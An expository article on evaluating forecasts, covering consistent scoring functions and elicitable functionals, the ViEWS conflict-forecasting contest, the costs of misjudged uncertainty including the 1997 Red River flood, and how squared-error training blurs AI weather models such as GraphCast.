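The asset value averages 1 over the long run. A statistician who knows the process forecasts the true conditional mean, $\sigma_t^2$. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Each issues 100,000 forecasts. As well as the three familiar measures, Gneiting used the relative error, which divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome. The table gives percentage error as a multiple of the outcome, so 1.00 means 100%.

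| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Forecaster who tailors the report | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the first three, the statistician scores best only on squared error. The pessimist, who ignores all information, scores best on absolute and percentage error, and the optimist scores best on relative error.

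The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error. The best forecast for absolute error is the median, which for this distribution is $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$. When $\sigma_t^2$ is at its long-run average of 1, the statistician's forecast is 0.545 above the median and the pessimist's is about 0.405 below it, so the pessimist is slightly closer.

The percentage errors are huge because the squared values are often extremely close to zero. The mean of $1/Y$ is infinite, so the (−1)-median does not exist, and the smaller the forecast, the better it scores.

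The fourth forecaster, whom Gneiting calls Mr. Bayes, knows what the statistician knows but also learns the error measure in advance, and he reports the number that minimises its expected value. That number is $\sigma_t^2$ under squared error and $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$ under absolute error. Under relative error it is $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$, the median after the density is multiplied by $y$ and renormalised. Under percentage error he reports a token $10^{-10}$, which caps the error at 100%. Mr. Bayes has the best score on every measure, tied with the statistician on squared error. The statistician does worse on the other measures because he reports the mean for all of them.

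The process is an extreme choice, because few business series come this close to zero this often. The few such series often reach zero itself, where MAPE is undefined.

### Consistent scoring functions and elicitable functionals

Statisticians describe the right pairing of measure and forecast with the word consistent. Let $T(F)$ be a functional, such as the mean or median of a predictive distribution $F$. A scoring function $S$ is consistent for $T$ if

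$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(T(F), Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_F[S(x, Y)]$$

for every distribution $F$ under consideration and every alternative forecast $x$. It is strictly consistent if no other forecast does as well. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean when the variance is finite, and absolute error for the median when the mean is finite. Percentage error is consistent for the (−1)-median.

A mismatch between the type of point forecast and the error used to score it can change the ranking of even serious forecasters. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) scores five forecasters of waiting times. When each issues its mean, the two best by squared error score 0.987 and 1.229. Under absolute error, the same means score 0.729 and 0.706, so the order reverses. When both issue medians instead, their absolute errors are 0.686 and 0.754, which matches the original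 order.

A functional is elicitable if some scoring function is strictly consistent for it. Means, quantiles and the (−1)-median are elicitable, but some useful summaries are not. In 1985 the economist Kent Osband found that every elicitable functional must have convex level sets, meaning that if two distributions share the same value $t$ of the functional, any mixture of them has the value $t$ too.

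The expected score under a mixture of two distributions is a weighted average of the expected scores under each, so a forecast $t$ that minimises both expected scores also minimises their average.

The variance fails the condition. An order certain to be 0 has a variance of zero, and so does an order certain to be 10. If an order is equally likely to be 0 or 10, its variance is 25. No scoring function can therefore reward a forecaster for reporting the variance alone.

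Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a popular risk measure in finance, fails as well. At the 90% level, it is the average loss in the worst tenth of cases. Gneiting's proof uses two simple distributions, which with numbers filled in look like this:

- Portfolio A loses nothing with probability 90%, 10 million with probability 5% and 30 million with probability 5%. The worst tenth of cases averages 20 million.
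- Portfolio B loses 16 million with probability 90% and 20 million with probability 10%. The worst tenth again averages 20 million.

Suppose a fair coin decides which portfolio the bank holds. The worst tenth of cases then consists of the 30 million losses (2.5% of all cases), the 20 million losses (5%) and some of the 16 million losses (2.5%), and the average loss across this tenth is 21.5 million. A scoring function that made 20 million the best report for each portfolio would also make 20 million the best report for the mixture, but the correct answer is 21.5 million.

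Both summaries can be rescued in company. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, the mean and covariance are elicitable as a pair. With one quantity, the mean of $Y$ and the mean of $Y^2$ are each elicitable, and together they determine the variance. CVaR works similarly with the quantile at which the tail begins. If $q$ is that quantile, then

$$\text{CVaR} = q + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(Y - q,\, 0)]}{1-\alpha},$$

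so a forecaster who reports both numbers can be held to them jointly.

Suppose a forecast is penalised 1 if it misses by more than $c$, and 0 otherwise. The best forecast is then the centre of the interval of width $2c$ that is most likely to contain the outcome. As $c$ shrinks, this centre approaches the most likely value, but Gneiting left open whether any single scoring function is strictly consistent for that value itself.

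### Naming the loss or the functional

Disclosing the loss or naming the functional, as Gneiting advises, prevents such mismatches. If the loss is disclosed, every forecaster can do as Mr. Bayes did and issue the point forecast that minimises expected loss under their predictive distribution. Organisers who name a functional instead should judge forecasts only by scoring functions that are consistent for it, though they can use more than one. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by RMSE and MAPE, among other measures, and Gneiting calls minimising both at once an impossible task.

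The ViEWS competition in forecasting armed conflict shows what can go wrong. Entrants forecast the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths in African countries and regions. The organisers had announced MSE as a measure, and later added one of their own, TADDA, meant to reward forecasts that got the direction of change right. TADDA takes the absolute error and adds a penalty when forecast and outcome lie on opposite sides of a tolerance band around zero. The band runs from −0.048 to 0.048, about a 5% change in deaths, and the penalty is the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge of the band. Under TADDA, a model that always forecast no change beat every entry.

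Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, worked out which forecast has the best expected TADDA score. If neither a clear rise nor a clear fall has a probability above 50%, the best forecast is the median, which then lies inside the band. If the probability of a clear rise is somewhat above 50%, the best forecast is the upper edge of the band. The best forecast lies above that edge only when this probability passes a threshold between 50% and 67%, and even then it is a quantile at or below the median. The same holds in reverse for clear falls.

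In one skewed example with a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120, the best forecast under TADDA is about 0.06. Forecasting zero gives an expected TADDA score of 0.216, which is lower than the 0.219 from forecasting the mean. Most competitors had tuned their models to MSE, so their forecasts were close to means.

Bracher and colleagues then tested the explanation on the contest's data. They built a simple predictive distribution for each country from its last nine months of deaths and took two point forecasts from each distribution.

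| Forecast | MSE | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the simple distribution | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Best TADDA forecast from the same distribution | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| Organisers' ensemble, tuned to MSE | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The same distribution yields one forecast that beats no change on TADDA and another that nearly matches the organisers' ensemble on MSE. With other window lengths, the means also slightly beat no change on TADDA, despite their handicap on that score. The contest's scoring committee ended up relying mainly on MSE because it did not want to favour models whose forecasts barely departed from zero.

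SEEPS, a score that many groups use for rain forecasts, is a similar case. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* shows that the best forecast under SEEPS lies where the forecaster's CDF crosses the CDF of the local climate. Two places with identical predictive distributions for tomorrow can therefore have different best forecasts. The score favours much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates.

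### How often the choice changes the ranking

However, there is evidence that forecast rankings often stay the same when the measure changes. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022) reports a large empirical study that found only small discrepancies between measures, especially those of the same type.

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods on monthly sales at a marketplace for field technicians. For individual customers, the same four methods led on both MASE and its squared-error counterpart, though in a different order. On the market total, their company's own method ranked second of 19 under one error measure and first under another. It ranked only 23rd of 25 on individual customers, so the unit of analysis mattered far more than the measure.

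Such agreement is expected when some methods are much better than others, or when outcomes are roughly symmetric and the mean and median nearly coincide. When the top methods are close, the choice of measure can still change which one ranks first. Islam and Mohammed found that, for individual customers, DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the customers together, had the best squared-error score, 0.806 against 0.831 for the foundation model TimesFM 2.5. TimesFM 2.5 had the best MASE, 0.926 against 0.932 for DeepAR.

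A stable ranking also doesn't show whether the forecasts suit their purpose. Two teams might agree on which method is best for a Gamma(2,1) product, then tune it to different measures and order stock for a demand of 2 or of 0.693. These comparisons also cover only measures of point forecasts. When Islam and Mohammed scored prediction intervals instead, the ranking for products with intermittent demand had a correlation of only 0.02 with the point-forecast ranking.

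## What a low error score leaves out

A forecaster can get the mean right every time and still badly misjudge the chance of an extreme outcome. RMSE, MAE and MAPE compare a single number with what happened, so the range the forecaster gives around that number doesn't affect the score.

### Three forecasters with the same mean

Suppose an outcome follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, or N(0,1). It might be the difference between a shop's weekly demand for a product and the usual level, in hundreds of units. Every week, three forecasters issue normal predictive distributions centred on 0, but each forecaster states a different standard deviation.

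| | Narrow forecaster | Accurate forecaster | Wide forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated standard deviation | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| RMSE of the mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stated chance of an outcome above 2 | one in a billion | 2.3% | 25% |
| Outcomes inside the stated 95% interval | 49% | 95% | nearly 100% |

The forecasters all give a point forecast of 0, so they have the same squared error each week, and over many weeks each one's RMSE approaches 1. Neither a longer test nor another scoring function would separate them, because identical point forecasts always receive the same penalty.

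Demand is more than 200 units above the usual level about once in 44 weeks. The narrow forecaster expects this about once in 19 million years, and the wide forecaster expects it every four weeks.

Gneiting proves that applying a consistent scoring function to the matching summary of a predictive distribution, such as squared error to its mean, gives a proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, no report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true distribution, but other reports can tie with it, as the narrow and wide ones do here. Scores that use the whole distribution separate the three forecasters. The CRPS is 0.65 for the narrow forecaster, 0.56 for the accurate one and 0.83 for the wide one, and the logarithmic scores are 4.32, 1.42 and 2.07 in the same order.

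### What the wrong spread costs

The shop's buyer has to order before knowing demand. Each unit short costs $9 and each unit left over costs $1. As with the bagels, the best order covers demand with probability $9/(9+1)$, or 90%. The 90% quantile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so the order depends on which forecast's standard deviation the buyer trusts.

Let $q$ be the order, measured like demand from the usual level. The units left over minus the units short always equal $q - Y$, which averages $q$. The expected cost is therefore

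$$q + 10\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Y - q,\, 0)],$$

where the expectation is the average number of units short. For N(0,1) it equals $\varphi(q) - q\,[1 - \Phi(q)]$, with $\varphi$ for the density and $\Phi$ for the CDF. The table gives orders in hundreds of units above the usual level and costs in hundreds of dollars.

| Buyer relies on | Order | Chance of running short | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
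| Narrow forecaster | 0.43 | 33% | 2.64 |
| Accurate forecaster | 1.28 | 10% | 1.75 |
| Wide forecaster | 3.84 | 0.006% | 3.84 |
| The mean alone | 0 | 50% | 3.99 |

The narrow forecast costs the shop about 50% more than the accurate one. The wide forecast costs more than twice as much as the accurate one, because the shop almost never runs short but has about 384 units left over in an average week. Ordering the mean costs only slightly more than using the wide forecast.

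The wide forecast can cost less than the narrow one. If each unit short costs $99, the best order is the 99% quantile, and the expected costs are 13.3 for the narrow forecast, 2.67 for the accurate one and 6.98 for the wide one. Ordering the mean costs 39.9. The accurate forecast has the lowest expected cost at any prices, because the best order under the true distribution is by definition the one that minimises expected cost.

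The buyer used only the 90% quantile of the predictive distribution. A shop with different costs can take the different quantile it needs from the same distribution, and a manager deciding whether to hire extra staff can use it to find the chance that demand passes some threshold.

### Risk that changes from day to day

A cautious buyer could ignore the stated distributions and use the RMSE as the spread. This works perfectly in the shop example because the risk is the same every week and the RMSE of 1 equals the true standard deviation. The buyer can assume a normal distribution with that spread around each point forecast and order 1.28.

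Now take a ferry company that forecasts the wind at its harbour. The forecast is the correct mean every day, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 knot on calm days and 5 knots on stormy days. If half of the days are stormy, the RMSE over all days is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 5^2)} = \sqrt{13} \approx 3.61 \text{ knots}.$$

A 95% interval based on this figure is the forecast plus or minus 7.1 knots. It contains nearly all calm-day outcomes but only 84% of stormy-day outcomes. Intervals that do contain 95% are plus or minus 2.0 knots on calm days and 9.8 on stormy ones. Over all days the pooled interval contains 92% of outcomes rather than 95%, because a mixture of small and large errors produces more extreme misses than a single normal distribution with the same variance.

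Suppose the ferry cannot dock if the wind is more than 5 knots above the forecast. The company would estimate the chance of this at 8% every day from the pooled RMSE. The true chance is 16% on stormy days and less than one in a million on calm days. The 8% is close to the yearly average but wrong every day, so the company would pay for standby buses on calm mornings and have too few of them in storms.

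### Scoring an ensemble

Weather forecasters often express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts that represents a predictive distribution. Its members may come from running the same model many times with slightly different starting conditions. The ensemble's spread is the standard deviation of its members.

One way to score an ensemble is to compute the squared error of each member and average the results. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast verification*, work out what this measures. If the predictive distribution has mean $\mu_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$ and the outcome is $y$, the average squared error of its members is

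$$(\mu_P - y)^2 + \sigma_P^2.$$

Now let the outcomes have mean $\mu_Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Q$. Averaging over them gives

$$\sigma_Q^2\,(1 + b^2 + r^2), \qquad b = \frac{\mu_P - \mu_Q}{\sigma_Q}, \quad r = \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q}.$$

The 1 comes from the scatter of the outcomes, which no forecaster can remove. The bias $b$ is how far the ensemble's centre is from the true mean, in units of the true standard deviation. The spread ratio $r$ is 1 when the ensemble has the correct spread, but the formula gives its lowest value at $r = 0$, when all the members are identical.

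| | Identical members | Narrow forecaster | Accurate forecaster | Wide forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio $r$ | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average MSE of the members | 1 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 |
| MSE of the ensemble mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The accurate forecaster scores worse than the narrow one, so a forecaster can improve the score by understating the uncertainty. Even if the narrow forecaster's ensemble is also off-centre by 0.9 standard deviations, its score is $1 + 0.81 + 0.11 = 1.92$, still better than the accurate forecaster's 2. A scoring rule is improper if a false forecast can score better on average than the true distribution, and a model trained on this rule would learn to make all its ensemble members alike.

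The other option is to average the members first and score only the ensemble mean. For a very large ensemble, the formula then becomes $\sigma_Q^2(1 + b^2)$, which does not depend on spread. With $M$ members drawn independently from the predictive distribution, sampling error in their mean adds $r^2/M$ inside the brackets. For ten members the scores are 1.01 for the narrow forecaster, 1.10 for the accurate one and 1.90 for the wide one, so here too a forecaster with a small ensemble can get a slightly lower score by understating the spread.

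The RMSE of the ensemble mean has no term for spread, so meteorologists compare it with the ensemble's spread. In a reliable ensemble, the two should match, apart from a correction for the limited number of members. However, *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) shows that average agreement is not enough to establish reliability, and that the comparison is valid only if bias adds almost nothing to the error. For example, if the correct spread is 1, an ensemble with a bias of 1 and a spread of 1.41 would pass, because the RMSE of its mean is $\sqrt{1 + 1}$, also 1.41.

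For the ferry company's forecasts, an unbiased ensemble with a spread of 3.61 knots every day could also pass, because its spread would match the RMSE exactly. It would still be far too wide on calm days and too narrow on stormy ones.

A better check compares spread with error separately for different kinds of days. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) does this for river flow forecasts and finds that ensemble spread fails at the extremes. It sorts each river basin's days into tenths by flow. Within each tenth, it subtracts the average error, so that a systematic miss does not count as a lack of spread. It then divides the standard deviation of the errors by the ensemble's spread, with a correction for the number of members. A result above 1 means the spread is too small.

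The correct way to average the spread is to average the variances and then take the square root, which gives 3.61 knots for the ferry company. Averaging the standard deviations of 1 and 5 knots directly gives 3 knots, which would make a perfect ensemble, with the correct spread on both kinds of day, look about 17% too narrow.

### The Red River flood of 1997

In April 1997 the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* of its review puts the damage in and around the two cities at $3.6 billion. Nobody died as a direct result, but most of the 60,000 residents had to leave their homes, according to MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007).

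The weather service's outlook at the end of February put the river's peak level, or crest, at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet with normal precipitation. The National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) describes how the city added a 3-foot margin to the 49 feet and prepared for 52. The river crested at 54.35 feet.

None of the forecasts came with a numerical measure of uncertainty. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another chapter of the review, explains that the 49 feet was approximately a median, so the river had about a 50% chance of reaching or exceeding it. The policy researcher Roger Pielke interviewed local decision makers that May and found that they had understood it in other ways, as quoted in Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*. Some had taken 47.5 and 49 feet as the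 lowest and highest possible levels, some had taken 49 feet as exact, and others had allowed for errors ranging from 1 to 6 feet.

The size of past errors was on record. *The Red River Flood Of 1997* (Pawley, 1999) reprints the weather service's spring outlooks for East Grand Forks that assumed normal precipitation, along with the crests that followed.

| Year | Outlook (feet) | Crest (feet) | Crest minus outlook |
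|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| 1982 | 42.0 | 37.1 | −4.9 |
| 1984 | 36.0 | 38.2 | +2.2 |
| 1985 | 35.0 | 25.8 | −9.2 |
| 1986 | 39.0 | 37.9 | −1.1 |
| 1987 | 34.0 | 33.1 | −0.9 |
| 1989 | 40.0 | 44.3 | +4.3 |
| 1993 | 37.5 | 35.6 | −1.9 |
| 1994 | 42.0 | 33.0 | −9.0 |
| 1995 | 37.0 | 37.8 | +0.8 |
| 1996 | 44.5 | 45.8 | +1.3 |

The RMSE of these eleven outlooks is 4.5 feet, so the city's margin of 3 feet was smaller than a typical error. A normal distribution centred on 49 feet with a standard deviation of 4.5 feet gives a 25% chance of a crest above 52 feet, and a 12% chance of one at least as high as the actual crest.

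This is a crude estimate from eleven springs. The largest errors came from outlooks that were too high, and only the 1989 crest was more than 3 feet above its outlook. Counting that one case gives a chance of one in eleven instead of one in four. For a city facing billions of dollars in damage, either figure would have been a reason to plan for the levees to fail.

The 1997 error was therefore not far out of line with earlier ones. The National Research Council points out that the forecast was good by the usual standards of forecast verification, with an error of about 5 feet, or 10%. But as with the shop, an error in one direction did much more harm than an error in the other. Building a levee a foot too high wastes some sandbags and labour, while building it a foot too low can let a city flood.

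Missing uncertainty was only part of the problem, because the forecasters were also repeating a number based on outdated information. A blizzard on 5 and 6 April brought one to three inches of precipitation, and the National Weather Service kept citing 49 feet for another week while it assessed the effect. Its timeline records that from 6 April it dropped the words tying the figure to normal precipitation, since more than that had already fallen. The service's *Forecasting Methodology* concludes that, in general, the river would not have exceeded the outlook levels along its length without the blizzard.

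The conversion from flow to water level also went wrong. Hydrologists use a rating curve fitted to past measurements, and in 1997 the river rose above every level they had measured. As they realised the curve was inaccurate, they raised the forecast from 50 feet on 14 April to 54 feet on the evening of 18 April, in steps of half a foot to a foot. Each time, crews tried to add another foot to the levees, until it was too late to move resources to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. The levees failed at water levels between 51.6 and 53 feet.

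It is hard to know what Grand Forks would have done with a probability forecast. Fargo, upstream, gave up certain streets to save others, while Grand Forks tried to save everything. When the weather service's survey team asked forecast users what they wanted, some asked for a range, some asked for a single best estimate, and others wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value. Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus*, argues that forecasters and decision makers alike concentrated on the most likely outcome and gave too little thought to a worst case.

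The model behind the 1997 outlook could not estimate uncertainty objectively, so the review recommended replacing it with a method that simulates many possible seasons and reports the chance of reaching each level. By March 2009, the outlook for Fargo gave the river a 50% chance of reaching 38.6 feet, according to MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009). That figure is also a median, but the stated 50% chance makes this clear.

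### When the mean is enough

Some decisions need only the mean. As Gneiting notes, choosing a point forecast is one case of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. The loss function determines how much of the predictive distribution a decision maker needs to know.

If the loss is quadratic, the mean is sufficient. Suppose a factory sets its own generator to a constant output $a$ a day ahead, and a power line makes up the difference between $a$ and the factory's demand $Y$. The heat lost in a power line is proportional to the square of the current, so the expected loss is proportional to the expected squared error of $a$ as a forecast of $Y$. The best output is therefore the mean of $Y$, however uncertain demand is. The factory would choose the same output and lose the same energy whether it used the narrow, accurate or wide forecaster. The variance would matter only for other decisions,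 such as whether to buy a thicker cable.

Many losses are roughly quadratic for small errors, because a smooth curve looks like a parabola near its lowest point. A household that sets its heating half a degree too high or too low loses little either way, and a good mean forecast of the temperature is all it needs. The approximation fails where losses change abruptly, as when water passes the top of a levee. It also fails for the shop, however small the error, because each extra unit of stock costs $1 and each missing unit costs $9.

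The mean is also enough if the payoff is proportional to the outcome. A wind farm that sells all its power at a fixed price has an expected yearly income equal to the price times its expected output. The expected yearly output is the sum of the daily means, even though wind is correlated from one day to the next. An owner comparing two sites on expected income alone doesn't need to know how much their output varies.

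An insurer can estimate its total claims by adding up the expected claims on each policy. Suppose it has 10,000 policies, each with expected annual claims of $3,000 and a standard deviation of $9,000. The expected total is $30 million. If the claims are independent, high claims on some policies largely offset low claims on others, and the standard deviation of the total is only $0.9 million, or 3%. The mean then describes the year's total almost fully, although it gives very little information about any one policy.

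But suppose a common cause, such as a storm, gives every pair of claims a correlation of just 0.01. The total still has an expected value of $30 million, but its standard deviation rises to about $9 million. The same average premium covers expected claims in both cases, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second to survive a bad year.

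## How squared-error training smooths weather forecasts

In 2023 several neural networks matched or beat the best physics-based weather model on root-mean-square error (RMSE). Their maps were also too smooth, with weakened storms, and the smoothing grew with lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). Squared-error training explains the blur and part of the good scores, because the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the states the atmosphere might reach.

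### The models of 2023

Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes the state of the global atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and forecasts the state six hours after the second. Feeding each forecast back in as input extends the run to ten days. The state consists of temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at many heights, at points about 28 km apart around the globe. In one version, each six-hour step produces about 86 million numbers. Huawei's Pangu-Weather is similar but combines separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

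GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast's developers minimised squared error, with fixed weights for each variable and height, over forecasts of up to 12 steps, or three days. According to *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), Pangu-Weather's developers used absolute error, so its target is the conditional median rather than the mean. The two are almost the same where the uncertainty is roughly symmetric.

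*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) scored these and other models on forecasts for 2020. The best networks had a lower RMSE than the mean of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble for the first three to six days. After that, the ensemble mean had the lower RMSE.

### The double penalty

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, and will raise the wind by 20 knots at the town it hits and leave it unchanged at the other. A forecast that puts the storm at A has no error if the storm goes there. If the storm hits B, the squared error is $20^2 = 400$ at A, where the storm never came, and 400 at B, where the forecast missed it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

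The alternatives are to forecast no storm or to forecast the same faint rise in wind at every town. The table gives the expected squared error, summed over the towns, for two possible towns and for ten.

| Forecast | Two possible towns | Ten possible towns |
|---|---|---|
| Full storm at one town | 400 | 720 |
| No storm | 400 | 400 |
| Faint rise everywhere | 200 | 360 |

Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 knots at one town, and every town is equally likely to be hit. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean at each town, which is a rise of 10 knots with two towns and 2 knots with ten. With ten towns, a forecaster who correctly predicts a 20-knot storm but has to guess which town it will hit has a much higher expected squared error than one who predicts no storm.

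Meteorologists knew about the double penalty long before machine learning, because it made improvements in resolution hard to measure. A sharper model has more small features to misplace. A physics-based model still produces full-strength storms because nobody fits it to minimise squared error, but training a neural network on squared error pushes it towards smoother forecasts with weaker storms.

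### The amplitude with the lowest error

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, worked out how far squared error shrinks a forecast. Let the outcome $Y$ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the forecast $X$ have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with the outcome. Here $s$ is the forecast's amplitude, meaning how strongly it varies from day to day. The expected squared error is the forecast's variance, $s^2$, plus the outcome's variance, 1, minus twice the average product of forecast and outcome, which is $s\rho$:

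$$\text{MSE} = s^2 + 1 - 2s\rho.$$

Completing the square turns this into $(s - \rho)^2 + 1 - \rho^2$, which is lowest at $s = \rho$. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number changes $s$ but not $\rho$, so a model that cannot predict any better can still lower its error by shrinking its forecasts. For $\rho = 0.6$:

| Amplitude $s$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
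| MSE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an MSE of 0.80. Shrinking its variations by 40% cuts the MSE to 0.64 and the RMSE by about 11%, without adding any information about the weather. By the law of total variance, the remaining 0.64 is the variance that the forecaster's information leaves unexplained.

As the lead time grows, $\rho$ and the best amplitude both fall towards zero, so the best forecast approaches the long-run average for the time of year. A full-amplitude forecast with no correlation has an MSE of 2, against 1 for that average, so its RMSE is $\sqrt{2}$ times as high. Brenowitz and colleagues trace this factor to a 1974 paper by the meteorologist Cecil Leith. They argue that any model that scores better on single forecasts at long lead times does so by artificially reducing the variance of its forecasts, and so underestimates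 the chance of unlikely events.

### Smoothing at each scale

Large features on a weather map are easier to predict than small ones. To separate them, Subich and colleagues split each map into waves of different lengths. The wavenumber $k$ is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, so $k = 100$ corresponds to a wavelength of about 400 km. The waves are mathematically independent, so the squared error of the whole map is the sum of the squared errors at each wavenumber.

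Write $P_k$ and $Q_k$ for the energy of the forecast and of the real weather at wavenumber $k$, where energy means the sum of the squared wave amplitudes. Write $C_k$ for the coherence, which is the correlation between forecast and reality at that scale. Then

$$\text{MSE} = \sum_k \left[P_k + Q_k - 2\sqrt{P_k Q_k}\;C_k\right].$$

Each term is the earlier formula with $s = \sqrt{P_k/Q_k}$ and $\rho = C_k$, multiplied by $Q_k$. The error is therefore lowest when the amplitude ratio at every scale equals the coherence at that scale. Planetary waves with a coherence near 1 keep almost their full amplitude, while small features with a coherence of 0.2 shrink to a fifth of their full amplitude.

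Subich and colleagues checked this on a coarser version of GraphCast at $k = 100$. During training, the amplitude ratio and the coherence stayed close to each other. The network first learned to smooth these waves, then partly sharpened them as it got better at predicting them. Longer training chains increased the smoothing at longer lead times.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) give a more general account in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, without assuming a simple model of how the forecast correlates with the truth. They apply the law of total variance to each wave and show that, at any scale and lead time, the energy missing from the best squared-error forecast equals the variance that the starting conditions leave unexplained.

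They also work out the double penalty for a wave. If a forecast has a wave of amplitude $A$ and wavenumber $k$ at the right strength but displaced by an angle $\Delta$ around the globe, its average squared error is

$$A^2\left[1 - \cos(k\Delta)\right].$$

A displacement of 50 km gives about 1,300 times as much mean squared error for a wave with $k = 200$ as for one with $k = 5$ and the same amplitude $A$. Leaving the wave out gives an error of $A^2/2$, which is lower once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength, or about 33 km for $k = 200$. Garg and colleagues put the threshold at about half a wavelength, but a wave displaced that far gives four times the error of leaving it out.

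Garg and colleagues then ran ten AI models from 30 starting dates. After one day, nearly all of them had close to ERA5's energy at every scale. By day 5, the seven models they list as trained on squared error were losing energy at fine scales, falling below half of ERA5's energy at wavelengths of about 500 km. By day 15, the loss had spread to wavelengths of about 1,300 km. The other three models, trained to produce distributions, kept their fine-scale energy, though one had too much.

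This comparison is only suggestive, because the ten models also differ in their data and training methods. Brenowitz and colleagues describe two of the seven, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, as trained on absolute error. This matters little for the blur, because absolute error favours a median forecast, which also leaves out small features whose location can't be predicted, but it means the comparison does not isolate the effect of squared error.

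In *WeatherBench 2*, Rasp and colleagues found that for most variables the AI models lost fine-scale energy between six hours and three days ahead, then mostly stopped losing it. This timing matches the one to three days of chained forecast steps used in training. ECMWF's ensemble mean kept getting smoother, which helps explain why its RMSE was lower than the AI models' at longer lead times.

Averaging also distorts quantities calculated from a forecast, such as wind speed. GraphCast forecasts the eastward and northward components of the wind separately. If the wind will blow at 20 knots from either the east or the west, with equal probability, both components have a mean of zero. The forecast then implies a calm day, although the wind speed will be 20 knots either way. Rasp and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds were increasingly too low at longer lead times, even though neither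 component was biased. For rain, HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, scored better than the smoother forecasts on SEEPS but worse on RMSE.

However, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that smoothing can help keep forecasts stable when a model runs on its own output for many steps.

### Changing the loss

To remove the incentive to smooth, Subich and colleagues first rewrote the squared error at each scale as an amplitude term plus a mismatch term:

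$$\text{MSE} = \sum_k \left[\left(\sqrt{P_k} - \sqrt{Q_k}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_k Q_k}\,(1 - C_k)\right].$$

The amplitude term is zero when the forecast has the right energy. The mismatch term penalises waves in the wrong place, but a model can also lower it by shrinking $P_k$. The researchers therefore replaced $\sqrt{P_k Q_k}$ with the larger of $P_k$ and $Q_k$. Making the forecast weaker than the real weather then no longer lowers the mismatch term, and it still raises the amplitude term. With a correlation of 0.6, the adjusted loss is 0.96 at an amplitude of 0.6 and 0.80 at full amplitude, so the best forecast is no longer the conditional mean.

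They trained the published GraphCast model further with this loss for about 26 GPU-days, starting with single six-hour steps and working up to 12 steps, and tested it on the weather of 2022. They measured blur by effective resolution, the finest scale at which a model still behaves realistically. The original model's grid points are only 28 km apart, but its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their energy at a wavelength of about 1,250 km. The retrained model's effective resolution was about 160 km.

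These two figures use different thresholds. The retrained model had no comparable loss of energy, so Subich and colleagues instead set its limit where long forecasts began to have too much energy. They also call the 25% cut-off somewhat arbitrary. The direction of the result is secure, though, because they repeated the extra training with plain squared error and with absolute error, and both models still smoothed too much.

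The sharper, retrained model predicted stronger storms but placed them no more accurately. Five days ahead, both models placed Hurricane Ian, in September 2022, within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the two models had equivalent position errors. The original's storms became increasingly too weak at longer lead times, while the retrained model's intensities stayed about as good as those in ECMWF's own starting data. At North American weather stations, the original model's winds were too weak at all speeds, and retraining largely corrected this. Temperature extremes were realistic in both models, probably because surface temperature depends heavily on elevation, which the models always receive as an input.

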